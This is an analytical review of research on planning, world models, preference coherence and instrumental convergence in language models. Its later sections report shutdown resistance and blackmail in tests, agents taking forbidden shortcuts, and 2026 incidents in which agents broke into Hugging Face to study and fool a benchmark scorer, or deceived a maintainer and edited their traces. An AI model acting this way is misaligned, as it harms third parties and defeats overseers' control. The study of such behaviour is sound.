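Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. They found that when the model writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words become active at the line break, before it has written any of the second line. If the first line ends in "night", for example, a feature for "light" might already be active. The researchers could change how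 the second line ended by suppressing the features for the planned word and activating those for another. The same change had no effect at other positions in the text.

This is evidence that the model represents a target ending about one line, or perhaps ten words, ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations hold only for the prompts the researchers studied, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input.

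A model can also choose an ending early without working back from it, so *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter test. A model plans only if some internal representation causes both the later word and the earlier words that lead up to it. Some models pass in simple cases. They have features for "accountant" that cause them to write "an" instead of "a", and removing those features changes the output. This requires planning only one word ahead. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

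*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the Qwen-3 models. The researchers weakened the features for one rhyme and strengthened those for another. In models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed the rhyme, which the paper calls forward planning. It also changed some of the words before the rhyme, but the paper concludes that the models don't plan backward. Those words could presumably change without leading up to the new rhyme.

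*What's the plan?* (2026) has more positive results. It reports that steering altered both forward and backward planning in all 23 open-weight models it covers, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters. It measures backward planning and successful backward planning separately, so part of the disagreement may be about what counts as planning.

There is evidence that language models represent a wanted outcome over about a line of text, but much less evidence that they backchain. These studies cover only what happens inside a network as it produces text. A model that writes out its reasoning before it acts can plan over many more steps, because it can read its earlier steps and continue from them.

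### When competence requires a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned to predict consequences, regardless of its design or training. Studies of individual networks can't show whether a different network would also learn to do this.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent has at least two actions, can see the current state, and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal as an input, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to this depth, the agent must satisfy

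chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

where δ measures how far it falls short of perfect.

The proof finds out what the agent has learned by giving it goals that work like bets. Suppose a robot has a sticky drawer that opens on 70% of pulls. We don't know this figure and can't see inside the robot. We give it a goal that it can reach in either of two ways:

- Press the left button, then pull the drawer ten times and have it open at most r times.
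- Press the right button, then pull the drawer ten times and have it open more than r times.

A perfect agent presses the button for the more likely result. If r is 6, the drawer has a 35% chance of opening at most 6 times, so the robot presses the right button. If r is 7, the chance of at most 7 is 62%, so it presses the left one. It would switch at that point only if the drawer opens on between about 65% and 74% of pulls. More pulls would narrow the range, and repeating the test for every action and state would give us a full model of the environment. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

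If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in our estimate of it is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent and a P of 50%, the error can be as large as 10 percentage points at a depth of 51 and 5 points at a depth of 201. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate needs about twice the depth for the same guarantee. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.1%, the error at a depth of 51 can be as large as 0.6 points, so the agent might treat the event as if it never happened.

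Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is perfect only at goals for the next step needn't have learned any of these probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best, not by how much. So the theorem supports attributing a world model to agents that can reach goals many steps away, and these are also the agents for which staying switched on is most likely to be useful.

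### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't show that the agent has preferences of its own. Someone gives the robot a goal, and it presses whichever button suits that goal, so it could want the drawer open in one test and shut in the next. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that such theorems all recover the world model by changing the task given to the agent. An agent that drops each goal as soon as someone gives it another can meet every condition of the theorem. Its preferences needn't be stable, and it needn't mind if they change. Richens and colleagues state that they don't assume von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Unlike the coherence argument, which derives a utility function from consistent preferences, this theorem derives only a model of consequences from competence.

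They add that the theorem shows that a model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes this limit clearer. It extends the result to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state, provided δ is below one half. In Cifuentes's proof, an agent can do as well as possible by choosing the right button and then moving at random, because with no deadline it will eventually return to the drawer as often as it needs to. The goals therefore test whether the agent knows the odds, but not whether it can find its way back to the drawer. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make his result false.

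The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other is a more serious limitation for questions about shutdown, because an agent can't leave a permanent shutdown. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the four-outcome example if Off is final, or to Sokoban, where a box can get stuck in a corner.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that do well only on average over a set of tasks. It emphasises that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must learn distinctions its tasks never test. If none of a robot's tasks depends on what its off switch does, doing them well is no evidence that the robot has learned what the switch does. A language model could still have learned this from text, since people have written a lot about switching machines off.

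## Tests of language models

Nobody writes a utility function into a language model. Developers train it to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and do well on tasks. If such a model avoids shutdown or takes resources nobody gave it, there are at least three possible explanations:

- Means-end planning: the model works out that it needs to stay on, or needs the resources, to achieve something.
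- Imitation: it has read a lot of text in which AI systems resist shutdown, and it produces more of the same.
- Obedience: it is doing the task as written, and the task seems to call for the behaviour.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the behaviour is planned, it should mostly stop when it is no longer useful. If it is imitation, it should change with the text the model learns from, and if it is obedience, it should change with the wording of the instructions. But the explanations can combine, since a model that accepts a task out of obedience may then plan how to finish it.

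### InstrumentalEval

Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval in 2025 to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. This is a reasonable suspicion because reinforcement learning selects behaviour by its results. The test has 76 written scenarios in six categories, including evading shutdown, self-copying and deception. Another language model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour being tested.

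Two finished models can differ in many ways besides their training, so following one model through its training is more informative. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) did this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. They tested 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The first came after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. The second came after preference training, in which it learns which of two answers is better. The rest came from reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check, such as maths and coding. The table gives some of the rates.

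| Checkpoint | Answers judged convergent |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The peak at step 200 is probably partly noise, since the rates just before and after it are much lower. The overall fall is less likely to be noise. Between the first checkpoint and the last, 13 scenarios stopped producing convergent answers and 3 started to. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end.

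Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct answers to maths and coding problems gives it little incentive to gain resources or preserve itself. On this view, reinforcement learning can improve a model's planning without making it seek power, because the training targets don't require power.

The result depends heavily on the judge. A second judge agreed with the first on 68.75% of answers on average, which Alparslan and colleagues call moderate. But a judge that labelled every answer non-convergent would have agreed with the first about 68.3% of the time. At the first and last checkpoints, its agreement with the first judge would have been exactly the reported 75.0% and 88.2%. The average difference between the two judges' scores at those checkpoints also equals the first judge's average score, as it would if the second had given almost every answer a zero. The second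 judge seems to have found very little convergence at any stage, so the rise and fall may come from the first judge alone.

Answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often write more than that before they reach an answer, so some may have reached the limit before proposing anything.

Alparslan and colleagues warn that a convergent answer doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal or would behave the same way elsewhere. Some of the scenarios also invite the behaviour they test for. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt. The prompt asks for its plans, including steps "that humans may not immediately notice", so a model that proposes something covert is answering the question.

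*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) shows that instructions can greatly change how often a model gives convergent answers. Hoscilowicz gave Qwen3 models the same 76 scenarios with one of two short endings. One told the model to put finishing its objective first and preserve its ability to act. The other forbade deception, resisting shutdown and similar behaviour. The larger model trained to follow instructions gave convergent answers 81.7% of the time with the first ending and 2.8% with the second. Its base version, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, went from 60.0% to 25.4%. Obedience explains most of the change in the instruction-trained model, but imitation is a more natural explanation for the base model's remaining 25.4%.

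### Imitation and role-play

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the imitation explanation directly by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems. More text about badly behaved AI led to more misaligned behaviour, while more text about well-behaved AI lowered the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Further training after this stage weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

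This is good evidence that imitation matters, although the score measures misalignment in general, not just the pursuit of convergent means. The evidence doesn't rule out planning, because a model could learn from text about AI what to aim for as well as how AI systems are supposed to talk.

Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that a general aversion to harming other agents could explain this, and the models may also have learned protective behaviour from human writing. Planning explains this behaviour less well than it explains a model keeping itself running, because keeping another model running seldom helps a model finish its own task.

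*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models for self-preservation by giving each the same decision in two roles. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a company was considering whether to replace its AI system with one that did slightly better on benchmarks. The model answered first as the current system, then as the proposed replacement. The researchers recorded how often it recommended keeping the current system when it was that system but switching when it was the replacement. Thirteen models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

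Migliarini and colleagues interpret a high rate as inconsistency, because a rational agent should give the same advice in both roles. That is true of an agent that cares only about the company's results. But an agent that wanted to be the system in use would choose itself both times, and its preferences could be consistent. We therefore can't tell from the rate whether a model lacks a coherent ranking or has one in which its own role matters.

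The effect of reasoning is more informative. Asking one open model to reason more lowered its rate from 69.8% to 37.9%, and letting another reason before answering lowered it from 85.6% to 41.6%. This pattern fits a quick answer in character better than careful planning, because we might expect more reasoning to raise the rate if planning were the main cause. But models that reason for longer are also more likely to notice that they are in a test, and Migliarini and colleagues couldn't rule out that this lowered the rate.

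When the researchers told one model to accept replacement, its rate of resisting fell from 76.6% to 32.1%, so obedience doesn't fully explain the results. A low rate isn't always a sign of good judgement. In a separate test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models with worse results.

### Shutdown tests

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message saying that its next request for a problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad's summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

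These models had a task to finish, and nothing in their instructions made allowing shutdown more important than finishing it. When Palisade told them to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when Palisade told it to allow shutdown even if that interrupted the task, and 2% when Palisade told it that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

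Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times for each version of the instructions. They measured compliance more strictly than Palisade did, counting a model as complying only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down.

| Situation | Complied immediately |
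|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| Same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

In the last three situations, o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each. A one-week replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, found that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts and in none of 100 runs with the clarified prompts. Finding no resistance in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

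The last row of the table is strong evidence against a general preference for staying on. Such a preference would persist after the model submitted its answers, whereas one that came only from the goal of finishing the problems would not. The model could still have a weak preference for survival if its preference for following instructions were stronger.

The models' written reasoning also supports the ambiguity explanation. In a third of the runs in which Gemini didn't comply immediately, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. There were fewer such runs when Gemini had advance instructions to allow shutdown, but 89% of them included this speculation.

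Critics answered that this is still instrumental convergence. The model gets its goal from the instructions, infers that shutdown would prevent it from reaching that goal, and so resists shutdown. A different task would give it a different goal but the same reason to stay on. Defenders of the reply distinguished this from a tendency to stay on that a model brings to every task. They thought resistance that came from the instructions was much easier to control, because developers could tell the model that some instructions take priority.

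Both sides seem to be right. In the shutdown tests, the models take their target from the instructions they obey and find the means by planning, much as the theatre's program would protect its own running time if it forecast that this was necessary. So the tests are evidence that models can have a target and a world model that includes their own shutdown, but little evidence that they have lasting goals of their own. One of Palisade's researchers later wrote that he and Nanda agreed the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, not an overall wish to survive.

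*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also discusses an Anthropic experiment that is harder to explain by obedience. Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most models in the study still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have the same priorities, so their assigned task can't have required it. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. Imitation of fiction is also plausible, since the emails read like the start of a thriller.

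### When the honest route is blocked

The best evidence for means-end planning comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which varied how useful a means was while holding other things fixed. The researchers gave ten newer models seven office tasks in a simulated computer system. In one, the model has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can scale the service down and ask for more money, or it can move credits from another team without approval. Other tasks involve a training run or a machine that is about to be shut down. Each task had an official route, a shortcut and eight variants, and the researchers ran each variant three times per model.

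The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The table gives the rates for six of the variants, each based on 210 runs.

| Variant | Took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Same, but success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Policy on the shortcut vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
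| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The most useful comparison is between the two variants that gave the same permission to use the shortcut. The models used it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. Means-end planning predicts this difference, but imitation doesn't obviously predict it. The effect of blocking the official route also fits planning. In the 83 cases where the records clearly indicate that a model took a shortcut for the task, the model had usually tried the official route first.

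The models' behaviour looks more like backchaining to a target than maximising. They mostly ignored the extra resources when they had another way to finish. Describing success as critical made no difference, although a maximiser that cared more about success should have been more willing to break the rules. But each of those two variants had only 4 cases, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

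Policies also restrained most models, which avoided the shortcut in over 80% of runs even when the official route was blocked. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in any variant, while two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases in which a model did. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, a policy reminder reduced shortcut use from 13 of 18 runs to 4 when the official route was blocked. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. They also note that some of the shortcuts aren't standard examples of convergent means, and that three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases.

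### How coherent the preferences are

None of these tests measures whether a model has a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure this in 23 models, using 500 outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, and fitted a noisy utility function to its choices. They then checked how well the function predicted choices they hadn't used to fit it.

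The function predicted larger models' choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a circle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model picked its answers by tossing a coin, 25% of sets would form circles.

The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treated firmer preferences as a sign of it, but the models could answer only "A" or "B". A model that couldn't rank two outcomes would still have to choose one, and might look indifferent between them. To tell the difference, we could improve one outcome slightly, such as by adding an eleventh scrappy win in the chess example, and see whether the model then clearly preferred it.

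Mazeika and colleagues also found that the values larger models placed on gambles were closer to the average utility of the possible outcomes. In 20 small scenarios, the researchers described two situations that led to a good or bad ending with different probabilities, such as a 70% chance of the good ending from one and 20% from the other. Larger models' preferences between the situations better reflected the endings each was likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, which suggests that it depends on the models' knowledge of the world. These tests asked models what they preferred, so they don't show whether a model would pursue a situation as a means to a good ending.

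When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that they choose the option with the highest utility, but it leaves many answers unexplained.

Later work disputes that a single utility function can describe a language model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examined seven open models' judgements about city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. It found circular preferences that no single utility function could explain, even with noise added and after controlling for the wording and order of the options. A statistical model that used several rankings predicted the choices better. This resembles the company board whose majority votes go in a circle even though each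 member's preferences are consistent.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, also found that no single utility function fitted models' estimates of how much a person would pay for things. Those estimates concerned the person's preferences, not the models' own.

A ranking may also have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven models had coherent rankings within areas such as policies and countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, promising that a sponsor would fund some outcome if the entry won. Other language models compared pairs of entries without knowing which prompt had produced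 them, and a 50% win rate would be an even result.

| Entry written with | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| A prize the model ranked high | A prize it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A direct request for effort | No such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" as its description | "Skilled" as its description | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% |

The models could write better when asked, but didn't do so for outcomes they said they preferred. This is what we would expect if they ranked outcomes but had no general tendency to act on the ranking. However, harmful prizes did make the writing worse, which complicates this interpretation. In three of the four areas, the prizes were lives saved, so even a low-ranked prize was good. A larger difference between prizes might therefore have had more effect. Zhou and Ackerman give a strong reason not to infer a model's motives from its answers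 to preference questions, but they don't show that outcomes never affect its behaviour.

### Coherence and convergent means

None of these studies directly tests whether models with more coherent preferences do more to pursue convergent means. Mazeika and colleagues come closest, but they compare the properties with models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rather than with each other.

As MMLU scores rose, the models' preferences became more coherent. Their liking for outcomes that would give an AI non-coercive power showed no clear trend, and their liking for coercive power fell. But models with higher scores were more opposed to having their strongest preferences reversed, which fits Bostrom's claim that agents will try to keep their goals. These results are again based on answers to questions, so they don't show whether a model would act to gain power or protect its preferences.

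The four-outcome example is a reason to expect only a weak connection between coherence and behaviour. An agent with many gaps in its preferences chose On as often as a maximiser, provided it could compare being off with its other outcomes. To test this in language models, researchers would need to measure coherence and behaviour in the same models and control for capability, because a more capable model might both answer more consistently and find more ways to reach its targets, even if neither caused the other.

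## Incidents in which AI agents took access they had not been given

In most of the tests above, a model answered questions about a situation or worked in a simulated office, so its actions couldn't affect anyone outside the test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to confine to a test environment broke into another company's computers. The agents worked for days and wrote out their reasoning, and no person had told them to break in. But because the incident wasn't an experiment, it is harder to tell planning apart from imitation and obedience than in the office tasks.

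### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company never intended to release accounted for most of the activity. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

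The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Its instructions said it would fail if it used any other approach. But some weaknesses don't offer a way in. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. One agent concluded that its task was impossible, found a place where other agents could see what it wrote, and asked for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700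 of them took part in the attack.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they got the flag. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to learn how it worked from private data at Hugging Face.

METR judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer, partly because many of them were already confident that their tasks were impossible. Fortune (2026) had reported a simpler motive in July: the models were looking for answers that would let them pass the benchmark. OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to steal solutions.

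### Working back from a passing score

We can set out the agents' reasoning in the same form as the theatre program's plan:

| Target | What the agents hoped would bring it about | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A passing score | Submit a flag that looks honestly obtained | A way to fool the scorer |
| A way to fool the scorer | Learn how the scorer works | Its code, or records of earlier runs |
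| Code or records | Search private data at Hugging Face | Access |
| Access | Use other people's credentials together with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems | Nothing, once agents had found both |

This is a reconstruction, and different agents carried out different steps. To find out why agents joined, METR had AI systems analyse the transcripts of 100 that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

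| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. The analysis picked one main motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. The distinction hardly matters for the question of backchaining, since both are means to a passing score.

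OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The actions were misaligned with the tasks' purpose, which was to measure hacking ability. But the agents' goal was to pass the tasks, and they seem to have chosen their actions to do that.

Some agents also changed plans when a method looked less useful. One that had coordinated hundreds of others hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software they had to attack. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it seemed to lose interest, though its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time. Another agent had prepared to tamper with the scoring of its own run. Shortly before submitting, it removed the tampering because it estimated that this had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its result. This is a rough version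 of the chess program's calculation about the technician, but to make it, an agent only needs to prefer passing to failing.

The tasks that agents discussed on the message board also fit this reading. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Means-end planning predicts a large difference, because an agent that can solve its task as intended doesn't need the board. Part of the difference may arise because agents with unsolvable tasks keep working longer and have more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part.

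The agents mistakenly believed that OpenAI would check their transcripts. No such check had been set up, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out. They pursued a means that didn't help them, whereas Thorstad's concern was that a means could help an agent without the agent pursuing it. The agents acted on their world model, and a perfect utility maximiser with the same false belief might well have done the same.

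### Habits, instructions and vague hopes

Some of the behaviour does not look like backchaining. METR found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something interesting. The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials in general fit more closely with Omohundro's idea that resources are useful for nearly anything. An agent can reach that conclusion by planning, but it could also have learned in training that more access tends to help.

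OpenAI found evidence of such learning. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent gained control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. In May, an agent in training had used someone's exposed credentials to look on Hugging Face for a file it lacked.

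Reinforced habit therefore probably explains much of the agents' readiness to probe, as it may explain the locked ramps in the hide-and-seek experiment. It does not explain as well why the agents formed theories about a scorer they had never seen and divided up the work of testing those theories. A system that only repeated what had worked before would have had little reason to experiment on a new scorer.

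Obedience to the original instructions can't explain the attack, because they ruled out other approaches. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server". But a quarter of the agents in METR's sample had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up work, and METR notes that agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks this training carried over to the improvised board.

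Most of this evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain their actions. It helps that they wrote openly about cheating and seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. A more serious problem is that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material, and some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and worries that its summaries exaggerated how well coordinated the agents were, so the real plans may have been messier than they appear in the table.

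### What the agents were willing to give up

The incident provides much less evidence about the agents' overall preferences than about their planning. Many of them recognised that the attack was out of scope, but ethical concerns rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged this and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to take part. A third kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. One agent asked the board whether to email a real researcher for data. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied.

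These look like aversions that stop some actions and not others, as we would expect from the four-outcome example with an added penalty. But each agent faced different choices at different times, so we can't tell from a few incidents whether an agent had a stable ranking of outcomes, let alone a complete one. To find out, researchers would have to offer the same agent many choices among the same outcomes, as they did with the questions about preferences.

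More surprisingly, several agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs or make them fail, to get information for the others. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to reject them however they obtained it later. One of them had plenty of time left but agreed to end its run early after others urged it to: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

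Bostrom's argument is consistent with this. If staying on is only a means, an agent that can no longer reach its goal has no reason to stay on. But that doesn't explain why it would help the other agents. METR found that agents shared discoveries freely and didn't seem to leave the work to others, so they must have cared about more than passing their own tasks.

Some agents also did things that could help only after their own runs had ended. They passed notes to successors, or left behind programs that would report on the scorer after they had submitted. This is some evidence that they cared about what happened later, but the beneficiaries were other agents trying to pass the same evaluation, so it doesn't show that any agent had a goal that would outlast the evaluation. Submitting an answer normally ended a run, so nobody could see what an agent would do with its access after passing. Many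 runs also stopped together early on 12 July, apparently because of something outside the agents' control.

METR found that the agents often reasoned about how to get around automated checks, but very rarely about how to avoid detection by people. No agent tried to alert a human. This is consistent with agents that aimed to satisfy the scorer and little else. These findings don't directly support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, though the agents did considerable damage in pursuit of a modest goal.

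### The UK institute's runs

A second incident is more useful for estimating frequency, because we know the number of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on cybersecurity challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some filters. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

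| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless.

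AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. This would make other routes more attractive, as with the blocked official routes in the office tasks. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. A backchainer might take another route if it found that route first, and a maximiser might if it thought that route more likely to work.

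The 21% is a shaky estimate because the runs weren't independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online. For the five other models, even 44 independent runs without an incident would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

AISI also can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that thinks a maintainer is part of the exercise may not have to overcome any aversion to deceiving him. Its planning would be the same, but we would learn much less about what it was willing to do to succeed.

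The same problem affects Anthropic's earlier disclosure, on 30 July, that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026). These tests ask a model to break into systems, so if a misconfiguration puts a real company where the model expects a practice target, the break-in may just be the assigned task carried out on the wrong machine. To count it as gaining access as a means, we would need evidence, like that in the Hugging Face transcripts, that the model knew the company was out of bounds and thought breaking in would help with something else.

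### How often agents do this

The participation rate in the Hugging Face incident depends on which agents are counted. About 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, and if that means at least 20,000, then at most 3.5% of them took part. Most of the others never found the board, so we don't know what they would have done if they had.

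These figures also come from tests without the usual safeguards. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. Clearer instructions similarly removed most of the resistance in the shutdown tests. OpenAI's experiments are preliminary, and even a hundredfold drop, for example from one agent in ten to one in a thousand, might not be enough for a company that runs very many agents.

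More incident reports won't settle the matter if they leave out the runs in which nothing happened. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all major AI companies. According to the report, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate what motives lay behind the worst ones and how training produced them. METR's own investigation didn't cover the origins of the behaviour in training, which were outside its agreed scope. OpenAI had also restricted access to the research model, so METR couldn't rerun the agents with solvable tasks or with nothing useful to find at Hugging Face.
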